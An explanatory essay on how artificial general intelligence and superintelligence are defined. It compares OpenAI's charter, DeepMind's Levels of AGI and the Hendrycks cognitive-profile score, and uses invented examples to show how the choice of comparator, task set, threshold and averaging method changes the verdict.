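# Definitions of artificial general intelligence, and whether they already amount to superintelligence

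## The two terms and the choices every definition makes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad ability at or above some human standard. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds humans across virtually all cognitive tasks. Both terms exclude narrow superhuman systems such as chess engines, which beat every human player but can do nothing else. People disagree about which human standard AGI must meet. Some say it must do what a typical adult can do, while others say it must outperform the best specialists. So two people can agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

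### Where the words came from

The higher level got a name first. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Good had already suggested a way to build one in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where the main problem was perhaps to match the inborn intelligence of a lizard. Engineers who managed that could probably go on to match a human baby, though at many times the cost. After that, "a further small percentage increase in cost" would reach the baby Newton and better. On this view, nearly all of the work goes into reaching an ordinary human mind, and going from there to genius costs little more. Good's guess for the date was 1978.

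Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper about how new technologies might set off arms races. He defined it as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in essentially any industrial or military operation. Such systems would not have to be conscious or work like a brain. Gubrud also doubted that they would stay level with people for long, or at all. He argued that a machine that reasons as a person does would never tire, would have direct access to calculators and databases, and could be copied in a factory without twenty years of schooling for each copy. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability," he wrote.

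AI researchers did not notice this use of the phrase, and about five years later a group of them coined it again. According to Ben Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and fellow AI researcher Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends asking for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The existing term "strong AI" had two drawbacks: it implied that a program like the chess champion Deep Blue was weak, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Legg's recollection in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025) matches Goertzel's. But Peter Voss,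 another researcher in their circle, says in an interview published by Intel that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the title together. The term then spread through a workshop in 2006 and a yearly conference from 2008, as Goertzel told Muehlhauser in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013).

Legg had meant "AGI" to name a field of study. But people online soon began using the term for a kind of machine and asking when it would arrive. That use needed a definition, and the group had not given one. Legg now says this was perhaps a mistake.

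"Superintelligence" was defined more clearly from the start. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) opens by defining it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. This establishes whom to compare the machine with, and roughly on what. It leaves "much smarter" vague, but makes clear that beating the average person is not enough.

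Since then the two terms have become confused. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, as saying that many people now say AGI when they mean ASI. Agüera y Arcas would rather keep generality and level of ability separate. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Even people at the same company disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that three OpenAI executives gave different answers within ten days that autumn. The president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the age of AGI. The chief executive, Sam Altman, had just said that the company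 was not quite there, and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it was 80% of the way there.

### Models, agents and jagged profiles

A *model* is a trained program that takes in text, images or other data and produces a response. An *agent* is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, for instance by searching the web, writing a program, running it and correcting the errors. An agent needs a *harness*, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results.

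A benchmark score therefore measures a model and its harness together. According to Huxiu's article, scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same questions varied by up to 37 percentage points, depending on the interface that connected the model to them.

AI systems also tend to have a *jagged profile*, with ability far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Legg described the models of late 2025 as able to converse in about 150 languages, which no person can do. But they were poor at picking up a new skill over weeks, as any new employee must, and unreliable at counting the lines that meet at one point of a diagram. Nobody can say whether such a system is as good as a human without first deciding how much weight to give each task.

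### Five choices

That is one of five choices that "human-level" and similar phrases leave open. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a theoretical paper, goes through most of them and concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition. This conclusion seems right about the phrase alone but too strong about definitions in general. Once a speaker states their choices, other people can test the claim, even if they would have chosen differently.

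The *comparator* is the person or group the AI is compared with, such as the median adult, a skilled worker, the best living expert or a whole scientific field. Legg uses what people can typically do. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated individual and expressly excludes the combined knowledge of all such individuals. People who leave "human" unspecified can pick the comparator afterwards. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, treats this as the decisive weakness of "better than humans" definitions, because their apparent success depends on quietly choosing a favourable reference class. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that the human bar also rises over time, as better tools and schooling make people more capable.

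Every definition also chooses a *task set*, the tasks that count. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Robots continued to struggle with physical tasks such as turning door knobs and doing laundry, and definitions of AGI gradually dropped such tasks. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes how AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then of whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. OpenAI's charter limits the set to "most economically valuable work", but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) observes that this leaves unclear both which tasks qualify and what "most" means.

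The *threshold* is whether the system must equal the comparator, beat it, or beat it by a wide margin. Definitions of ASI usually set a higher threshold than definitions of AGI, and they also change the comparator from ordinary people to the best ones.

An *aggregation rule* turns many scores into one verdict. A definition can use the average score, require success on a majority of tasks, or use the lowest score. Legg uses the lowest, so by his definition a system that fails at any cognitive task people can typically do is not AGI. For a system that is strong at some tasks and weak at others, this choice may matter more than any other, because high scores can raise the average but not the minimum.

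The last choices are the *conditions*: cost, speed, tools and the required success rate. AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies the future of AI, separates AI that can reproduce a human's work at any price from AI that can do so as cheaply as the human. Only the second kind could replace many workers. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, put two of the missing choices, the threshold and the cost, into the name. The success rate can matter just as much. According to Huxiu, GPT-6 Astra could work alone on tasks of about 12 hours if the required success rate was 50%, but only on tasks of about 70 minutes if it was 80%.

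### One system, six verdicts

An invented example shows how much each choice matters. Suppose a system attempts five kinds of task many times, and people attempt them too. The numbers are the percentages of attempts that succeed. The system appears twice, once with no limit on spending and once with a budget equal to a person's wage for the same task.

| Task | System, any cost | System, human wage | Median adult | Professional |
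|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a business report | 90 | 75 | 60 | 85 |
| Solve mathematics problems | 90 | 70 | 40 | 95 |
| Plan a trip on a fixed budget | 80 | 55 | 70 | 90 |
| Learn an unfamiliar card game over a week | 40 | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Cook dinner in a stranger's kitchen | 10 | 5 | 90 | 95 |

A lenient but reasonable definition counts a system as AGI if its average score over the four desk tasks is at least the median adult's, whatever the cost. The system averages 75 and the adult 60, so it is AGI under this definition. Each variation below changes one of the definition's five choices and keeps the other four the same.

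| Choice changed | New rule | System | Needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The starting definition | 75 | 60 | AGI |
| Comparator | Professionals in place of the median adult | 75 | 90 | Not AGI |
| Task set | Cooking counts too | 62 | 66 | Not AGI |
| Threshold | At least 20 points above the adult | 75 | 80 | Not AGI |
| Aggregation rule | At least equal on every task | 40 (card game) | 70 | Not AGI |
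| Conditions | No more than a human wage | 55 | 60 | Not AGI |

The system and its scores are the same in the first row and in the three rows that change the comparator, the threshold or the aggregation rule. People who write about AGI have proposed each of these changes in some form.

The choice of tasks can also make the system look better. Someone who wanted a bolder headline could count only the reports and the mathematics, where the system and the professionals both average 90, and announce that AI now matches experts. The professional column combines the scores of a consultant, a mathematician, a travel agent, a card player and a chef, each of whom would do worse in the others' trades. A system that matched the whole column would therefore be more broadly capable than any human, even if it was no better than an expert at any one task. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that a system at expert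 level across a broad set of tasks, and no higher, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between the paper's informal definitions of AGI and ASI.

Suppose the engineers now improve only the card game, raising the system's score there from 40 to 70. The system then meets the strict rule, since it at least matches the median adult on every desk task. But its average rises to 82.5, which also puts it past the mark of 20 points above the adult. It was therefore never human-level on every task without also being past that mark. Its average is still below the professionals' 90, so it would not count as superintelligent by Bostrom's comparator. With higher starting scores on the other three tasks, though, it could have passed 90 as well.

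AGI and ASI may be two thresholds with a stretch of progress between them, or one system may cross both at once. Gubrud's 1997 remark leans towards a single crossing, and AI Impacts likewise expects the first human-level system to be superhuman in practice. Whether they are right depends partly on how a definition of AGI makes the five choices, and partly on how uneven the abilities of real systems turn out to be.

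## AGI as performance on human tasks and work

Many of the best-known definitions of AGI concern only what a system can do. Under these definitions, a system counts as AGI if it performs enough human tasks or jobs well enough, whether or not it is conscious or thinks as people do. OpenAI, survey researchers and Google DeepMind have each written such a definition, and some are much harder to meet than others.

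### OpenAI's charter

The charter that OpenAI published in 2018 reserves the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company also promises to stop competing with any careful rival that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. The definition could therefore affect when this promise applies.

"Highly autonomous" excludes a system that does excellent work only while a person checks every step. The charter does not specify how long the system must work alone or how often it may ask for help. RAND, an American research organisation, uses a similar definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, but counts only performance on tasks, not autonomy. One reason to separate autonomy from performance is that the developers of an AGI might choose not to let it act alone, as Morris, Sohl-Dickstein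 and colleagues (2023) point out in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*.

"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. AI Impacts imagines an AI that replaces every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts for much less money, and it is unclear whether that AI has outperformed anyone. Goertzel told Musser that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, but worked faster. The charter also doesn't specify which humans an AI must outperform, and beating the average accountant is much easier than beating the best one. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind think the charter's wording best fits a system at the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

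"Most" could mean most tasks, most jobs or most wages. A system might handle 60% of the tasks in an economy but cover only a third of the wages, if those tasks were low-paid. In *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd takes the charter to mean that employers would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job, which is stricter than "most". In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo goes further and assumes that AGI makes it feasible to do *all* economically valuable work with computers.

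The phrase "economically valuable" sets a standard that economists can measure through wages and prices, but Morris and colleagues doubt that it captures everything people mean by intelligence. Artistic creativity may produce books that sell, and emotional intelligence may help a chief executive, but neither has a clear price of its own. Taken literally, the phrase also includes physical work such as plumbing and surgery, but OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 suggests to Morris and colleagues that the company did not have such work in mind.

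Tying the task set to the economy is also a problem because the economy changes. Once a machine does a task almost for free, employers stop paying people to do it and pay them for something else. If "economically valuable work" means whatever people earn money from at the time, each task that machines take over drops off the list, and the definition becomes harder to meet. A fixed list, such as the jobs of 2018, would solve this, but the charter does not contain one.

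OpenAI has not kept to one wording either. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work or autonomy. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles Altman published in 2026 focus less on a future AGI and more on the present.

### High-level machine intelligence

Researchers who survey AI experts usually ask about "high-level machine intelligence" rather than AGI. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers and defined high-level machine intelligence as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. Later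 surveys kept both instructions.

This definition is much stricter than OpenAI's. It requires "every" rather than "most", so a machine that could do everything except fold laundry would not qualify. It also requires the machine to work "more cheaply", which rules out one that did all human work extremely well but cost ten times a human's wage.

High-level machine intelligence has also had a weaker definition. The questionnaire that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom gave experts in 2012 and 2013, reprinted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, defines it as AI able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Müller and Bostrom then asked how likely it was that machines would surpass any human in most professions within 2 or 30 years of that point. The two questions cover the same tasks and differ only in whether machines are compared with a typical human or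 the best one. Forecasts from this survey and the later ones are dates for different events.

Small changes in wording can shift the forecasts by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) pooled 1,714 answers from a 2023 survey and found a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. For the full automation of labour, the date in the same survey was 2116. This gap is odd because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too.

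RAND explains the 69-year gap by saying that full automation requires deployment as well as ability. But the 2017 version of the question asked only when machines "could be built" to do any occupation better and more cheaply. If respondents read it that way, they gave very different dates for nearly the same event. The surveys are therefore weak evidence about when AGI will arrive under any particular definition, and even the 2023 forecasts are now three years old.

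### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold for AGI with a grid. One axis is *performance* (depth), or how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is *generality* (breadth), or the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance.

| Level | Performance required | Example of a narrow system | Name for a general system |
|---|---|---|---|
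| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | General non-AI |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | Emerging AGI |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | Competent AGI |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The image generator DALL-E 2 | Expert AGI |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue | Exceptional AGI |
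| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Artificial superintelligence |

A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including *metacognitive* tasks such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical skills make a system more general, but AGI does not require them. Showing that a system can do the required tasks is enough, even if no one deploys it.

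The percentiles refer only to adults who already have the skill. For writing in English, for example, the comparison is with people who are literate and fluent in English. This sets a higher bar than comparing the system with all adults. The median adult cannot translate a contract from Japanese at all, so a system at the 50th percentile of people who can is far better at it than the median adult.

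Google DeepMind researchers have also used other comparison groups. *From AGI to ASI* defines AGI as median human level on most cognitive tasks and equates this with Competent AGI, although the median human level is a much lower bar for any specialised skill. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Legg is a co-author of all three papers.

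Superintelligence is at the top of the same column of the grid as Competent AGI. Both cover the same range of tasks and differ only in the performance they require. Competent AGI has to match at least the median skilled adult, while superintelligence has to outperform everyone. Morris and colleagues add that a superhuman system might also do things no person can do, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals, but the top level doesn't require such abilities.

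The top cell is in one respect easier to reach than superintelligence as Bostrom defined it, because a system would qualify even if it only just beat the best human at each task. *From AGI to ASI* sets a higher bar by requiring a superintelligence to outperform large groups of experts. Other people use "AGI" for something that already belongs in the top cell. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists one such definition, an AI that performs all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans".

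### Where real systems stand

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the best language models to be Competent at a few tasks, such as short essays and simple programs, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated the models Emerging AGI overall. The paper's 2025 revision still describes Competent AGI as a level that no public system has achieved.

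Todd reached a similar verdict in early 2026. The systems of the time were superhuman at reading and recalling text. They were at expert level on programming tasks of several hours and on scientific questions with known answers. But Todd judged them worse than almost all humans at:

- projects that take more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom
- finding their way around websites and other visual environments
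- dealing with people who want to cheat them, for instance while running a vending machine
- learning from more than about a week of experience, or knowing how sure to be of an answer

Todd concluded that these systems did not meet the definitions of AGI given by Google DeepMind, OpenAI or the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton's definition requires AI to be at least as good as humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

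Parts of this assessment are already out of date. Todd also listed original research as a weakness, but *From AGI to ASI* gives several results from later in 2026. These include a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers. AI also translated a program of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks, so long projects are now possible for AI, at least in software. These results show a large improvement in AI's best performance, but they are weaker evidence about its performance on the bathroom and vending machine tasks.

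*From AGI to ASI* also contains the most recent placement on the grid by Google DeepMind researchers. It describes current models as superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough" to be AGI, which puts them below Competent AGI on the grid. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that in September the company was describing AGI as close.

Others disagreed that month, after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, joined Brockman in saying that AGI was here. But AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition, test or threshold. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, the education writer Stefan Bauschard (2026) applied the charter's wording and found that the public evidence did not yet show AI outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

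The consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), even called Astra "competent AGI". Forrester was using its own four-stage scale, so the label doesn't move Astra up a level on Google DeepMind's grid. A system reaches Forrester's first stage by being effective within a specific domain under close supervision. Morris and colleagues would require far more breadth.

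These placements are informed judgements. Nobody has measured a system against the whole grid, because the tests do not exist. Morris and colleagues chose not to propose a benchmark in 2023. Burnell and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that there was still no clear framework for measuring progress towards AGI, and they found large gaps in the existing tests of attention, learning, social skills and metacognition.

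### One uneven system under each definition

Suppose a system performs at the 95th percentile of skilled adults on 70% of tasks and at the 20th percentile on the other 30%. It works alone and costs less than a person. These numbers are invented, but people who call AI jagged are describing roughly this kind of uneven performance.

The system is AGI under the charter's definition if "most" means most tasks and "humans" means typical workers, since it beats the typical worker on 70% of tasks. If "most" means most jobs, the result depends on how performance on tasks translates into performance in a job. Suppose every job consists of ten equally important tasks, drawn at random from the whole set. If the system must beat the typical worker at every task in a job, it succeeds in only about 3% of jobs, because 0.7 to the tenth power is about 0.03. If its strong tasks can make up for its weak ones,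 so that only its average percentile has to be above 50, it needs at least five strong tasks out of ten, which about 95% of jobs have.

Real jobs lie between these two extremes. An excellent report can make up for a dull presentation, but a surgeon who diagnoses well must still operate well.

On the Levels of AGI grid, the system's level depends on the share of tasks it must perform at that level. Morris and colleagues require a minimum performance over "most" tasks. If that means more than half, the system is Expert AGI, because it is above the 90th percentile on 70% of them. But elsewhere in the paper they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. At 90%, the system is Emerging AGI, because it reaches only the 20th percentile on too many tasks. No required share makes it Competent AGI, the level in between, because it drops from Expert to Emerging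 as soon as the share exceeds 70%.

| Definition | How to read it | Verdict on the system |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Beat typical workers on most tasks | AGI |
| OpenAI's charter | Beat typical workers in most jobs, on average over each job's tasks | AGI |
| OpenAI's charter | Beat typical workers in most jobs, on every task in the job | Not AGI |
| OpenAI's charter | Reach the 99th percentile on most tasks | Not AGI |
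| High-level machine intelligence | Every task, better and more cheaply | Not reached |
| Levels of AGI | More than half of tasks | Expert AGI |
| Levels of AGI | At least 90% of tasks | Emerging AGI |
| Superintelligence on the same grid | Beat every human on most tasks | Not reached |

The choice of comparison group can also change whether a system counts as AGI. *From AGI to ASI* uses the median human instead of the median skilled adult. If the system's weak tasks are specialised, such as translating Japanese contracts, performing at the 20th percentile of skilled people still puts it well above the median human, so it is AGI by that paper's definition. If its weak tasks are things nearly everyone can do, such as planning a day's errands, about four in five people do them better than the system, and it counts as AGI only if 70% of tasks is enough to be "most".

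### Whether an open list of tasks is a fatal flaw

In the example, someone could get the headline they wanted by choosing the task share after seeing the results. *A Definition of AGI* similarly complains that, across the whole debate, the criteria for AGI keep shifting as AI masters tasks that once seemed to require human intelligence, and that the ambiguity leads to unproductive arguments. Morris and colleagues admit that their grid does not settle which tasks count, what share a system must master, or whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be required.

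The grid also divides breadth into only two kinds, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to this. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they propose five levels of generality instead. That would distinguish partly general systems from narrow and general ones, but someone would still have to decide which tasks to count.

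Todd accepts that the line is arbitrary, because breadth and ability both increase by degrees, but still thinks it is worth drawing near the human level. An AI with narrower abilities than a person remains a tool that makes workers more productive, while one that could do almost everything a person can would be more like an addition to the workforce. It could also do AI research, and so might speed up its own improvement. Goertzel is less attached to the line, and told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". Morris and colleagues defend imprecision by arguing that people are also uneven across tasks and still count as generally intelligent.

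Todd is right that a vague boundary can be useful, but mainly for cases far from it. A chess engine is clearly not AGI, even without an exact list of tasks. The systems of 2026 are much closer to the boundary, so whether they count as AGI can depend on which tasks are listed. Publishing the tasks, the comparator and the required share before testing a system can keep people from choosing the verdict they want. Morris and colleagues want testers to keep adding tasks to a benchmark, because nobody could list everything a general system might be able to do. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues were still working with academic researchers to build tests that developers would not see in advance.

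## AGI as a profile of human cognitive abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, bases its list of tasks on psychology, where researchers have tested human cognitive abilities for over a century. It requires an AGI to equal or surpass a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its abilities. The co-authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory of intelligence behind the paper's test.

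### Ten abilities and a hundred points

That theory, called Cattell-Horn-Carroll, sorts mental abilities into three layers. The bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as rotating a shape in the mind. The middle layer groups them into broad abilities, such as reasoning and visual processing. The top layer is general intelligence, or *g*, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. McGrew lists 16 broad abilities, including smell and touch, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the physical abilities and use ten domains, each worth 10% of the total.

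| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
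| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film shown last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain's ten points are split among narrower abilities. In reasoning, for example, induction (finding the rule behind a set of examples) is worth four points, deduction and understanding what other people believe are worth two each, and planning and adaptation are worth one each. GPT-5 earned seven points: half of those for induction, none for adaptation and all the others. The adaptation test is a card game in which the player must work out a hidden sorting rule after being told only "right" or "wrong".

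GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 17 of those points came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing. It scored no higher on storage, retrieval or speed. Both models scored zero for storage because they kept almost nothing from one conversation to the next. In retrieval, both earned four of the six points for fluency but none of the four for avoiding made-up facts.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of setting a fixed exam, and anyone can use the best tests available at the time to judge whether an AI can do them. This makes it harder for a company to raise a model's score by training it on the questions, but two careful graders may arrive at different totals. One version of the paper gives GPT-5 58% instead of 57%.

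No scores for 2026 models appear to exist. In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the original scores. In its review of GPT-6 Astra, AGI Society noted that some proposed dimensions of general intelligence had not been tested directly on that model. Todd guessed in early 2026 that GPT-5.4 in a harness would score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, but would not reach 100%.

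A new score for memory would depend on whether the test counts the harness, meaning the software and tools around the model. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds that use a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, users can make up for a model's lack of lasting memory by pasting a whole project into its context window, the text it can take in at once. They argue that this is expensive and fails on tasks in which weeks of information accumulate. Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because the model is becoming hard to separate from the rest. They admit that this is a little like saying that a calculator makes its owner more intelligent.

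People also keep notes, so a system that reliably finds and uses its own notes after a month seems to achieve much of the purpose of long-term memory storage. But a grader who followed Hendrycks and colleagues closely might still give it few points for storage.

### How much an empty domain should cost

Adding up the points gives the arithmetic mean of the ten domain scores as percentages, so strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this can mislead. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its worst part, and warn that an AI with a total of 90% but no long-term storage would have a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

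Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages called generalized means. For *n* domain scores, s₁ to sₙ, the formula is:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent *p* determines how far strong domains can make up for weak ones. At p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. Low scores count for more as *p* falls. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores, is used instead. At p = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. As *p* approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, which is the measure Legg uses.

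Fourati's coherence-adjusted score is the average of M(p) over every value of *p* from −1 to 1:

Coherence-adjusted score = ½ ∫₋₁¹ M(p) dp

Suppose a system scores 100% in nine domains and zero in the tenth. The arithmetic mean of its scores is 90%. The geometric mean is zero, because it multiplies the scores together and one of them is zero. At p = 0.5, the formula averages the square roots of the scores, nine tens and a zero, to get 9, then squares that to get 81%. The coherence-adjusted score is about 36%.

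| Type of average | Nine full domains, one empty | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 90% | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 81% | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence-adjusted score | 36% | 7% | 24% |

The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are Fourati's. GPT-5 also scores zero in one domain, so its geometric mean should be zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks, which gives 16%. With a billionth, the geometric mean would be about 8%. The coherence-adjusted score depends much less on this choice, and would still be about 22% if the zero were left in place.

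These measures reward fixing the worst weakness. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for storage and is otherwise the same. Its arithmetic mean would rise by only three points, to 61%, but its geometric mean would jump to about 55%.

Fourati's main argument for a stricter average is that abilities depend on one another. For example, reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs lasting storage. Fourati also points out that GPT-5's 24% under the stricter average is closer than 58% to the 10% to 18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak support, because the same model would have scored higher on easier puzzles.

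The stricter averages give strange results for people. A deaf adult who could do none of the listening tasks would have a geometric mean of zero, but nobody would say this person lacked general intelligence. The result also depends on how finely the abilities are divided. When Fourati uses geometric means within the domains as well, GPT-5's auditory score drops from 60% to almost nothing, because the model had full marks for recognising speech but none for rhythm, musical judgement or telling apart the sounds within words.

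A score of zero in one domain matters to the extent that other tasks depend on that domain. Nearly any job that lasts for weeks needs long-term storage, while few need a sense of rhythm. Neither kind of average reflects this difference, and neither do equal weights. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted double, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 66%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. When a system's abilities are this uneven, its profile is more informative than any single number.

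### Whether tests made for people work on machines

Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from a short test because human abilities are correlated, as Charles Spearman reported in 1904. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), later studies found that a single factor usually accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. That factor also helps to predict how people will do at school and at work. So a person's good score on number puzzles is evidence about many abilities the test didn't measure, but a machine's score may not be.

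An early example is the program in Sanghi and Dowe's *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (2003). It had about 960 lines of code and averaged 96 on 12 IQ tests, where the human average is about 100. It used keywords such as "number" and "sequence" to identify the type of question, then tried a few common patterns, such as adding the same amount each time. Its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5, and it did poorly on tests of general knowledge and language.

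Sanghi and Dowe retyped most of the questions in a form the program could read. For questions it could not take at all, such as picture puzzles, they gave it the average score for random guessing. A person who scored 96 could also hold a conversation, follow a recipe and find the way home, but the program could do none of these things.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) say in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that the purpose of the exercise was to expose this gap. They argue that IQ tests take for granted many abilities that almost all people share. An IQ score also compares a person with a population, and there is no natural population of machines to provide an average. In people, completing a number series is closely linked to general intelligence, but a student's program could do it with a handful of rules. Keeping only the questions that machines fail wouldn't help, because the result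 would be like the distorted letters websites use to keep out bots, which can tell people from machines but don't measure intelligence.

*A Definition of AGI* avoids the simplest version of this problem. Its ten domains come from a theory of human abilities rather than a list of things AI does badly, and a program that only completed patterns would score close to zero. But we still cannot infer from the test what a system will do outside it. An adult with full marks could probably learn to run a shop, but an AI with the same score would have to demonstrate that ability separately. Todd suspects that even a score of 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some of the missing abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark.

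Some evidence suggests that abilities are correlated in AI too. Krakauer collected the scores of 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Among the eight benchmarks with enough data to compare, models that did better on one tended to do better on all the others. For 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation, far more than in people. Krakauer also cites an earlier analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, in which a single factor accounted for about 66%.

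This correlation arises partly because, as Krakauer notes, newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, and partly because developers train models on similar data and aim for the same benchmarks. The correlation may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, the single factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models specialised in reasoning. The later group contains just four models, so the drop could be due to chance.

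These benchmarks cover subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge, but they do not test whether a model remembers last week's conversation. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage, so a high score in mathematics does not guarantee even a modest one in storage.

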